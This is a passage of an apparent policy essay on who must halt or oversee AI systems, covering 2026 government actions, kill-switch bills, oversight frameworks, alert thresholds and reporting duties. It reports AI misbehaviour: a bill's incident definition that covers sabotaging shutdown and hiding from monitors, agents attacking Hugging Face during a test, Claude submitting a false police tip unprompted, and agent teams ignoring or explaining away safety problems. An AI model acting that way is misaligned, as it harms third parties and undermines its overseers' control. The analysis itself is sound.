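In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers, which were meant for something else, to restrict two versions of a model that Anthropic had just released. Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5 went to the public on 9 June, with software that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. After someone demonstrated a way around these safeguards, the department issued a directive on 12 June that barred all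 foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked for Anthropic.

Export controls are poorly suited to a dangerous model because they govern who may receive a technology. The directive did not bar American citizens from using either model, however dangerous it was. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by citizenship instead of withdrawing the models from everyone, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass while a Canadian hospital lost access.

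The government cited national-security authorities but, as Perez recounts, never published the directive or stated its legal basis. It also didn't disclose a specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

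Anthropic's complaint about process is stronger than its complaint about harm. A regulator that must wait for harm will often act too late, but without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the directive was a sensible precaution or an overreaction. Anthropic might also have struggled to challenge the directive in court. Congress has exempted most decisions under the main export-control statute from the ordinary judicial review that the drilling companies used. If the directive rested on that statute, it would have been hard to overturn even if it was arbitrary.

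The department restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after Anthropic trained new software to block the bypass. Perez points out that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this step, in which someone decides what a company must prove before it can restart.

No federal statute is designed for halting AI systems. An executive order on AI, signed a week before the directive, does not specify who may order a halt, and it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Later in June, the government relied on voluntary agreements when it asked OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI complied under protest. State AI laws mostly require reports, assessments or disclosures, and don't give officials power to interrupt a system.

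The government therefore got one company to withdraw two models and another to delay one, though it had no evident duty to do either. If officials had learned of the bypass and ignored it, nobody would have had much ground for a legal complaint.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed giving officials a power designed for the purpose. None of their bills had become law by early December 2026.

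| Bill | Status | The official's power | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House since July | The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown or a milder measure after an incident | Keep the ability to shut down, report incidents and obey orders |
| MONITOR Act | In the Senate since 3 December | A new regulator could refuse to approve a model | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
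| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft of 2 December | The Commerce Secretary could block a release or order an emergency halt | Meet government safety standards and admit government evaluators |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the Secretary both a duty and a power. The Secretary "shall by rule require" large AI companies to maintain the ability to cut off users and shut their systems down. But after an incident the Secretary "may order" a company to act, and the order must be proportionate. A company that disobeys could pay up to $20 million a day.

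American courts would probably enforce these two provisions very differently. A court could compel the Secretary to make the rule, which is due within 90 days of the bill becoming law. But because of *Heckler*, someone injured by a runaway system would have little hope of forcing the Secretary to issue an order.

The power is narrower than the bill's title suggests, because it applies only once a "covered incident" has occurred. The definition covers unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage, but also sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The last three need not have hurt anyone, so the Secretary could sometimes act before a disaster. However, the bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they attacked Hugging Face in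 July, so OpenAI could argue that the attack didn't count. The Secretary could answer that it was no longer a test once the agents reached the open internet. It would be better to settle this in the bill than during an emergency.

The bill would also avoid the fault that Feldman found in the drilling moratorium, because the Secretary could give orders only to the company involved in the incident. But if the incident revealed a weakness that other companies' models shared, the Secretary could not use this power to suspend those models.

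A company that receives an order can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, likewise wants any government restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override it. These are sensible protections against an official who halts too much, and the desire for them is understandable after June, but they don't address the failure to halt a system when necessary.

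Under the AI Kill Switch Act, if the Secretary issues an order, he must send Congress a report on the incident and his reasons for acting, but he need not report a decision not to issue one. Companies would already have to tell him about every covered incident within 15 days of learning of it, so Congress could require him to explain in each case why he did or didn't intervene. This would give him a duty to consider using the power without forcing him to shut down a system that people depend on.

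In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest current proposal. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, describes a "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This authority is a power, and neither her description nor the account by Hashim and colleagues includes a duty to use it. The Commerce Secretary would get the power almost at once, while most of the bill would take 18 months to take effect. The bill would also put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. That could matter as much as the power to halt models, because officials who have watched a model fail a test can't later say they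 had no reason to worry about it.

The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would change what happens when a regulator does nothing. Under an emergency power, a dangerous model keeps running until an official acts. Under an ordinary licensing system, a model stays off the market until an official approves it, so delay hurts the developer, which has lawyers and a strong incentive to complain. This does much to solve the problem of regulatory inaction before release. It helps much less once an approved model turns out to be dangerous, because an official must again decide to step in.

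All three bills will lapse if they haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and each would then need a sponsor to introduce it again. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven other AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House. There is some support in both parties. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and Hashim and Irwin (2026) noted in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backs a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

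## What must human overseers and automated monitors do?

A power to halt an AI system is of little use unless somebody notices when the system needs halting. Companies usually give this job to an employee who watches the system while it runs, or to software that alerts an employee. The EU AI Act's stop-button rule doesn't specify when the employee must intervene.

A human overseer's duty comes mainly from her job. The riders at Davis station had, at most, a duty to respond to an accident they happened to notice. The overseer takes on the heavier duty to keep looking for one. It is fair to hold her to that duty only if she can carry it out, and companies sometimes give people the job without the means to do it.

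### When is an overseer able to do the job?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on any of the available actions and follow through.
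- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

How much power and knowledge an overseer needs depends on the system. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing software that assesses university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its recommendations and report faults to the supplier. An overseer's self-control can fail because she is exhausted or because the job is too dull for anyone to stay focused, as watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles might be.

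According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions make a person morally responsible for reducing a risk, and the fourth also makes her effective. A racist who overrides the admissions software whenever it ranks people of colour highly is an ineffective overseer but fully responsible. A conscientious overseer whose stop button is broken is neither effective nor responsible, because she has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The same is true if her employer ignores her objections by default. But an unattractive option is still a real one, so an overseer with a working button isn't powerless just because pressing it would halt the whole production line.

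A formal right to override a system doesn't make someone responsible for its mistakes. Suppose a bank lets an employee overturn its software's loan refusals. She has twenty seconds for each case, sees only a score, and must write a report whenever she disagrees with it. The software then rejects hundreds of people because of a data error that never appears on her screen. She had permission to approve those loans, but that doesn't show she could have known which ones to approve. The bank chose the time limit and the screen, so it is the obvious place to look for a breach of duty. The reporting rule adds to the problem, because overseers may let a bad decision stand if they think they can't justify an override in writing.

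Inability is not always an excuse, though. An overseer who skipped her training is like von Wright's soldier who never learnt to swim. And an overseer who realises she can't do the job properly should at least tell her employer.

The three conditions are too broad to serve as a general account of responsibility. A rider at Davis station who understood what was happening and stood beside the button met all three, but people disagree about whether she had a duty to press it. The conditions work better as a test of whether it is fair to hold someone to a duty she has for another reason, such as her job.

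Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, break the conditions down further, which makes it easier to see who is at fault. An overseer can lack knowledge because the relevant information never reached her, because she failed to notice it, or because she misread it. The first is usually the fault of whoever designed or organised the system. The other two may be her own fault or result from a bad interface or poor training. Her ability to intervene depends both on her own skill, authority and willingness and on whether a suitable intervention is feasible at the time.

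Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers, because people in different positions can see and fix different things.

| Layer | Example from a hospital | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist checks an AI-generated report on one patient | Correct the report |
| Systemic | A system designer watches for declining performance across many scans | Retrain the system |
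| Compliance | A compliance officer reads patient reports | Require the hospital to have the system retrained |

A radiologist who keeps finding the same error can correct each report but can't retrain the model, so doing her job well includes telling someone who can. Extra layers of oversight can also give everyone an excuse to leave a problem to somebody else. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found this risk even with two formally designated overseers. They also warn against making overseers responsible for harm they can't prevent, since they then become scapegoats for the designers or the organisation.

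### The drone experiment

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how responsible overseers feel when software narrows their choices. Each of the 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos in which an autonomous delivery drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant should take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

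Faas and colleagues divided the participants into four groups. One group could choose any of six actions. For the other three groups, a simulated AI greyed out some actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine situations, the correct action was among those available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated how responsible they felt on a seven-point scale.

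People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they had understood less and had less to do with the crash. The other three groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt, so a choice between two actions was apparently enough to make people feel more responsible. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar in all four groups. The paper is inconsistent about the AI's responsibility, since the abstract reports no change between groups but the results include a significant difference between having one action and having six.

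The group with one action also made better and faster decisions, unsurprisingly, since in the first nine situations they could select only the right action. Cutting the options from six to four or two brought no significant improvement. The software therefore helped only when it left the overseer no choice between actions, and Faas and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to require a human overseer in such a system. Participants could still reject the one remaining action, but across all groups they rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

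The participants were presumably not drone experts, and no real drone was at stake. A more important limit is that the experiment measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. Nobody could have prevented the tenth crash, so by the standard of Sterz and colleagues nobody was responsible for it. Participants who chose among several actions that could not prevent it still felt more responsible afterwards than those offered only one. Some of them may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have prevented. If they were not, a company could make its overseers feel responsible by offering them choices that make no difference. Faas and colleagues also see this danger and argue that such choices should not satisfy a law requiring human oversight.

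### A driver who doesn't have to watch the road

A law can also give someone the power to intervene while relieving her of the duty to watch. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does this for the "user-in-charge" of a self-driving car, who is in the car and in a position to control it but is not doing so because an authorised self-driving feature is switched on. The relevant provisions are not yet in force. Carrilho, writing for the website Net Zero Compare, reports that the government aims for full implementation in 2027.

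The user-in-charge doesn't have to watch the road. Under section 1 of the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". The official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), explain that a car is not capable of autonomous travel if a person has to monitor it to keep it safe or legal. Such a car therefore fails the self-driving test.

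Section 47 protects her from prosecution for the way the car drives, with a few exceptions, such as when she has tampered with the equipment to use the feature where it isn't authorised. Suppose she looks up from her book and sees the car drifting towards a cyclist, and the car has given no warning. She is able to grab the wheel. These sections neither forbid nor require it, and she would commit no driving offence by going back to her book. Morally, she would be in much the same position as a rider beside the stop button, provided she could take over safely.

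Her position changes when the car issues a "transition demand", a signal that she must take control within a set period. The government must set requirements designed to ensure that she can perceive the demand and has enough time to respond, that the car drives safely in the meantime, and that it alerts her again when the time runs out. The car must also respond safely if she never takes over.

The Act imposes this apparent duty to take control only indirectly. Under section 48, the user-in-charge loses her protection once the transition period has ended, and section 49 treats her as the driver, so the ordinary law of driving applies to her. The sections on the user-in-charge don't make it an offence merely to ignore a transition demand. Even after the period ends, she keeps her protection for an offence that results from the car's failure to cope safely without her. If she is prosecuted,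 she normally has to prove that the period had not yet ended.

The user-in-charge need not act until she is called on, like the Virginia men who were "liable to serve as jurors". If she takes over, she is still protected from the consequences of what the car did earlier, as long as she drives as a careful and competent driver would.

Since she need not watch, the Act makes others responsible for the car's safety. Every authorised vehicle must have a company or other body with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. Vehicles without a user-in-charge will also need a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey.

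### Can an automated monitor have a duty?

A transition demand changes a person's legal position even though no human decides to send it. Sanctions fall on the company responsible for the vehicle, although the software's role might suggest that it has duties of its own, such as a duty to send the demand in time. Under the Act, a vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" when it does something that would be an offence if a person did it, but the vehicle is not prosecuted. The government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

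On one view, a duty can be purely functional, so something has a duty if it has a job to do and there is a standard for judging whether it has done it. An automated monitor whose job is to cut off an AI agent that breaks into another computer would then have a duty to do so. This view has some practical appeal because people in danger care more about whether the agent is stopped than about what stops it. Its defenders can add that the law already gives duties to companies, which have no minds of their own.

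The rival view is that only someone who can answer for a failure can have a duty. Faas and colleagues note that most philosophical accounts limit moral agency to beings with the capacities of a typical adult human, which excludes computer systems as well as very young children. The functional view also faces a practical objection. If a monitor owed a duty to the victim of a break-in, she would have a claim-right against the monitor, but she could not get compensation or an honest explanation from it. The comparison with companies fails in the respect that matters most to her, because a company can pay her, and its managers can explain what went wrong and change how they work.

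The conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose for responsibility don't quite settle whether an automated monitor can be responsible. A monitor that can cut off an agent has causal power, and it may have more information than any employee. Self-control is harder to satisfy because it requires the ability to decide on any of the available actions. A program that halts a job whenever a risk score passes 0.9 cannot decide to let the job continue. People could reasonably disagree about whether a language model that reads the evidence and gives reasons for its verdict decides anything.

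A company can set standards for its software without resolving this question. The Automated Vehicles Act uses rules written for drivers as the standard for the car and makes a company answerable when the car breaks them. Talk of a monitor's duty becomes harmful when someone uses it as an excuse. If "the monitor failed in its duty" were a complete answer to a complaint, the person harmed would have no one to hold responsible. The excuse might well persuade people, since participants in the drone experiment held the AI about as responsible as its developer.

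### Who sets the thresholds and receives the alerts?

Whatever the monitor's status, people decide what it looks for, what it can do and whom it tells. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that overseeing an AI agent consists largely of making such decisions in advance. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of professional emails an hour, declining some requests and passing others to her. If she approved every reply, she might as well not have the agent, but if she only looked at monthly statistics, she would miss a reply that gave away unpublished work.

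Baum and colleagues think the human overseer's role obliges her to write down the rules and values the agent must follow, and when it must refer something to her. Her role also obliges her to inspect what the agent did afterwards and improve the rules. They also think she must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

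That seems right if answering means explaining what happened and helping to fix it, but too harsh if it means blame. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures in specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and assign responsibility differently for each. If she forgot to mention unpublished work, she is plainly at fault. If the agent broke a clear rule, the fault may be the developer's, unless she had seen the agent break the rule before and done nothing.

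Choosing an alert threshold can be harder than writing a rule, because the threshold affects how much time other people must spend checking alerts. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and each alert takes five minutes to check.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged | 9 | 5 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 300 | 20 |
| Time needed to check every alert | About 26 hours | About 2 hours |

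The low threshold is safer only if the company hires enough reviewers to check the alerts. One reviewer working eight hours can check only 96 of the 309. If she takes them in no particular order, she will reach about three of the dangerous actions on an average day, whereas with the high threshold she would reach all five that the monitor flagged. A manager who chose the low threshold without hiring enough reviewers can't say that he erred on the side of caution, or blame the reviewer for the six or so dangerous actions she never reached.

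An automated monitor's powers determine when a person has to decide whether to intervene. If the monitor can only send alerts, someone must be available to respond. If it can halt the system itself, whoever configured it has in effect decided beforehand that a halt is worth the harm it may do. That decision may be easy for an experimental model in a laboratory. But in an ambulance dispatch system, a halt triggered by a false alarm could kill a patient. The person configuring that monitor has to consider the same lesser-evil question as an engineer at the switch, but before knowing the facts of the emergency.

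An alert should also go to someone who can act on it. If a night-shift analyst receives it but can't stop the system, and the manager who could stop it is asleep, neither can prevent the harm. Whoever designed the procedure should have given the analyst authority to stop the system or a reliable way to wake the manager. OpenAI's August procedure is better in this respect because the alert goes to teams that can pause the work.

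### Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police

An AI model that can use the internet might contact the authorities without anyone asking it to. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form saying it might have information about one of the killings.

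The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date as 7 October. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of misbehaviour the company had found, and describes the impact of the cases as minimal.

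The model apparently wasn't trying to solve a murder, so the incident is little help in deciding whether a model should report a crime that it has good evidence of. It does show how easily a model can make a report, since the form was open to the public and no employee had to read the tip before the model sent it. Employees do read conversations before Anthropic or OpenAI refers a user to the police, so someone has a chance to notice a mistake and it is clear who decided. In Philadelphia, only the tip's recipients had a safeguard that worked.

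The police department said in its statement that technology companies "must take all appropriate steps" to prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement, citing the victims and grieving families behind unsolved cases. The duty does belong with the developers. Anthropic chose to let the model act on live webpages that nobody had selected, when it could have used copies of the pages or blocked the model from submitting forms. Anthropic has said that it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

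Some people might still want a model to report serious wrongdoing without being asked, since it may be the only witness. The main argument against this is that the model will often be wrong. O'Reilly's *whistle blowing models*, a commentary on the idea, predicts a surge of false positives that would harm people who were merely curious or unconventional. A model talking to millions of people could make many more mistaken reports than any human informant, even if it were wrong less often. It also can't be held accountable for a false accusation.

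A model has less drastic ways to respond to suspected wrongdoing. It can stop its own work, which usually affects only the task but can be dangerous if people depend on that work. It can also alert a person the deployer chose in advance, as the email agent does when it refers a message to the head of the research group. That person can look for an innocent explanation before calling the police, and can be held responsible for the decision if the report is false.

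## Does imposing a duty improve intervention?

Even if a power to intervene doesn't imply a duty, a legislature or an employer can add one in the hope that more people will use the power. Evidence on whether this works comes mostly from child protection and aviation, along with a recent experiment on AI agents. That evidence is easier to judge if we first know how often people intervene when no law requires it.

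### Rescue without a legal duty

In 1964 newspapers reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping. Researchers have since questioned that account, but it led the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané to stage emergencies and observe who helped. They found that people are less likely to help when others are present. They attributed this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible because others could act.

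A victim cares more about whether anyone helps than about how likely each bystander is to help. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, although on average fewer than four of the roughly 16 bystanders present did so. Each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%.

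This is compatible with diffusion of responsibility. Suppose a lone bystander would help 70% of the time, while each member of a group of ten would help only 25%. If the ten decide independently, there is still a 94% chance that at least one helps.

The 90.9% figure depends on a broad definition of intervention that included calming gestures as well as pulling an attacker away. The conflicts also ranged from heated arguments to serious violence. Under this definition, the two riders who briefly pulled at McCluskey on the escalator might have counted as interveners.

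Philpot and colleagues found no significant difference in intervention between the three countries. Dutch law punishes some failures to help a person in mortal danger, and English law does not. But the finding is weak evidence about the effect of the law, because many of the conflicts were too mild for the Dutch offence to apply.

In *Rescue Without Law* (2006), the law professor David Hyman compared documented rescues with documented failures to rescue in the United States. Rescues outnumbered failures to rescue by a margin that surprised him, and he told the University of Illinois News Bureau that "you don't need laws to get people to rescue one another".

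His comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A rescuer and a survivor can both describe a rescue, but a failure to rescue is recorded only if somebody discovers that a bystander could have helped. Perez's count of AI incidents has the opposite bias because it leaves out many successful stops.

Hyman's finding also doesn't show whether a legal duty would persuade the people who don't help. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?*, only Vermont, Rhode Island and Minnesota had a general duty to rescue when he wrote. Because there are so few states to compare and Vermont's fine is so small, American experience shows little about what a duty with serious penalties would do.

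### Does a duty to report uncover more child abuse?

Many places require certain professionals to report suspected child abuse. Western Australia introduced this duty for child sexual abuse, and *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification* (2016) compares reports from the years before and after. The figures are annual averages for reports by people the law covered.

| | Before (2006–08) | After (2009–12) | Increase |
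|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 662 | 2,448 | 1,786 |
| Investigations | 451 | 1,363 | 912 |
| Confirmed cases | 160 | 327 | 167 |

Investigators confirmed about twice as many cases after the law, but only about one in eleven of the additional reports led to a confirmed case, compared with about one in four reports before it. The increase in reports also overwhelmed the investigators, and the share they looked into fell for two years before recovering.

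The duty probably caused much of this increase, because reporting rose sharply as soon as it took effect. But the comparison is with the same state before the duty, so publicity or training that came with the law may also have contributed. An unconfirmed report may still be accurate, since investigators may lack proof.

Some American states require every adult, not only professionals, to report suspected child abuse. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) used data on 204,414 children reported as physically abused in 2013. States with a universal duty had no higher rates of reported or confirmed abuse than other states. Members of the public were more likely to make reports in those states, but reports from both the public and professionals were less likely to be accurate, and the drop was almost twice as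 large for the public. Extending the duty to everyone seems to have changed who reported without uncovering more abuse.

Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024) examined universal duties to report, compulsory training and anonymous reporting, using American data from 2019. None of the three was associated overall with the likelihood that investigators would confirm a report. Although the confirmation rate is useful for measuring accuracy, it is a poor measure of whether a duty is worthwhile. In Western Australia, the rate fell while investigators identified twice as many abused children.

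There is little evidence on whether a duty to report causes more intervention. *Does mandatory reporting legislation increase contact with child protection?* studies Canadians who were abused or neglected as children. Those born after 1965, when Ontario introduced the country's first reporting duty, were more likely to have had contact with child protection services. But contact also increased in provinces that had not yet passed such a law. The paper attributes this to the influence of Ontario's law, though a general change in attitudes to child abuse would explain it equally well. *Mandatory Reporting* (2026), a review of five decades of research, says it is unclear whether any study has produced causal evidence.

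People under the same duty can also behave very differently. In *Institutional Variation in Child Maltreatment Reporting*, Baron, Baum and colleagues (2026) studied Michigan public schools using records from 2017 to 2024. At some schools almost no pupils became the subject of a report, while at others more than half did. Differences in staff's skill at recognising high-risk cases explained more than twice as much of this variation as differences in their preferences about reporting. Schools that reported more also tended to be better at spotting serious cases, so cutting or equalising reporting rates would generally leave more high-risk children unreported. Training people to recognise abuse may therefore do more good than threatening them with a penalty, though the American data suggest that merely requiring some training isn't enough.

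In *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022) compared the United States, which has mandatory reporting, with Germany, which doesn't. They similarly concluded that doctors' own inconsistency influenced reporting more than legislation did.

A reporting duty can also make people disclose less. *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion* describes adolescents in India who avoid counselling and sexual health services because every adult must report child sexual abuse. It also cites American studies in which people who knew about a reporting duty were less likely to disclose abuse or suicidal thoughts. The majority in *Tarasoff* dismissed a similar worry about therapy as speculative, but these studies give it some support. They don't show how people who threaten others would react, but chatbot users who learn that the company must report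 them could easily stop mentioning their plans.

### Pilots who land anyway

Airline pilots have a much more specific duty. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise not properly set up as it nears the runway, its approach is "unstable", and airline policy generally requires the crew to "go around", or break off the landing and climb away. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017).

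These pilots have a duty to go around, as well as the training, controls and authority to do it. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) surveyed pilots and managers to find out why pilots so rarely go around. Pilots considered the criteria for going around unrealistic and underestimated the risks of landing. Managers were mostly disengaged from the problem, and the industry had come to accept non-compliance as normal.

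Some of the landings may have been sensible. Crews reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, and Blajev and Curtis argue that pilots should go around only when landing would be riskier. A rule that requires a go-around after every small deviation will sometimes make the flight more dangerous. Once pilots get used to ignoring the rule in those cases, they may also ignore it when a go-around is needed.

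The potential benefit is still large, though probably smaller than the 54% of all accidents that Blajev and Curtis suggest going around could prevent. They multiply the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing by the 83% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, that a go-around would have avoided. But excursions are only one type of landing accident, and the 83% may not hold for the others. Just over half of landing excursions also followed a stable approach, so a rule about unstable approaches would not have required those crews to go around.

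Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines install automatic alerts, set targets for compliance, revise the criteria so that pilots take them seriously, and follow up every unstable landing without penalising the crew.

### Naming a safety lead in a team of AI agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether AI agents also neglect problems that somebody else could fix. They gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of one manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the agents were meant to cooperate.

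One job was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27 of them. That would cost at least $1,445 a patient on average, while the budget was enough to treat only 14 patients. The agents therefore had to choose between missing the 95% target and overspending.

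Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five models. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. The second job was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team safe at one job will be safe at another.

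To find out what went wrong, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the agents' transcripts and told it to quote evidence for every finding. In the sepsis job, teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. Some agents passed the problem to another agent, explained it away or ignored it. These differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis job and 16% in the news job. The 84% doesn't prove that the differences caused the advantage, because the researchers observed these behaviours and did not assign them.

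They then tried several ways of organising the teams. The table shows how many percentage points each way added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged across all five models, with the single agent included for comparison.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 12 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26 | 1.5 |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15 | 5 |
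| Safety lead and safety document | 32 | 8.5 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4 |

Naming a safety lead worked very well in the sepsis job but hardly at all in the news job. Adding a document that set out the safety requirements gave the most reliable results. In a third set of jobs, which involved writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of Claude Opus 4.1's teams above those of a single agent.

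In another arrangement, Srinivasan and colleagues told every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, whoever had caused it. This did not reliably close the gap. These programmers had as much permission to change one another's work as a safety lead, and similar instructions to use it, so much of the safety lead's advantage seems to have come from singling out one agent. Human workplaces might learn from this, but AI agents have no jobs to lose or colleagues to offend, and the researchers tested only Claude models.

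Software could get a perfect safety score by treating every patient for sepsis, but this would waste a great deal of money. Whoever imposes a duty therefore still has to decide how much unnecessary treatment is worth accepting.

### How likely must the danger be?

A simple calculation helps with decisions of this kind. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *B* the benefit of intervening if it is, and *C* the cost of intervening if it isn't. The expected gain from intervening is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. This is positive when:

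*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a mistaken intervention does as much harm as a correct one does good, intervening is worthwhile only when the danger is more likely than not to be real. If a correct intervention does 99 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, a 1% chance of danger is enough. Someone beside an escalator stop button should therefore press it on quite weak evidence that a person is trapped, since a needless stop usually does little harm.

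In Western Australia, about 9% of the additional reports made under a reporting duty led to a confirmed case. Roughly speaking, those reports were worth making if identifying an abused child does more than about ten times as much good as an unconfirmed report does harm. Many people would accept that trade-off, though an investigation can frighten an innocent family.

The formula lets a benefit to one person offset a harm to another. Anyone who thinks the workman on the sidetrack has a right not to be killed will want a higher threshold when a mistaken intervention would seriously harm an innocent person. The formula also doesn't determine who has to intervene. It is more useful for deciding what a duty should require, because a duty to intervene below the threshold would do more harm than good if people obeyed it.

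### One million conversations

Suppose a chatbot company scans one million conversations, of which ten come from users who are really planning violence. Its software detects 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That sounds accurate, but it produces:

- 9 true alerts, which is 90% of 10
- about 10,000 false alerts, which is 1% of 999,990

Only about one alert in 1,100 is true, because there are so many more harmless conversations that can trigger false alerts. By the formula, a duty to report every alert to the police would be worthwhile only if a correct report did more than about 1,100 times as much good as a mistaken one did harm.

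Now suppose employees read each flagged conversation before anyone contacts the police. They recognise eight of the nine dangerous users and dismiss 99% of the false alerts, so they report 108 people, about 7% of whom are dangerous. Suppose also, for illustration, that a mistaken report is a loss of 1 unit, a correct report is a gain of 100, and each review is a loss of 0.01 in staff time and privacy.

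| Policy | Correct reports | Mistaken reports | Cost of reviews | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report every alert | 9 | 10,000 | 0 | −9,100 |
| Review every alert, then report | 8 | 100 | 100 | 600 |

On these assumptions, an alert is strong enough evidence to justify an investigation but far too weak to justify a report. The company could reasonably have a duty to investigate alerts, and a duty to report only those users who still seem dangerous afterwards.

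*B* is the value of a correct report, and most reports won't save a life, because some users would never have carried out their plans and the police will fail to stop others. So even if a life is worth more than 1,100 needless police visits, a correct report may not be. If one correct report in a hundred prevents a death, saving that life takes about 110,000 needless visits. Even if *B* is much higher, reviewing the alerts first remains the better policy until a correct report is worth about 9,800 mistaken ones, because reviewers miss only one of the nine.

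Sending every alert to the police would shift the work of review to them and expose thousands of innocent people to police scrutiny.

### The incentive not to look

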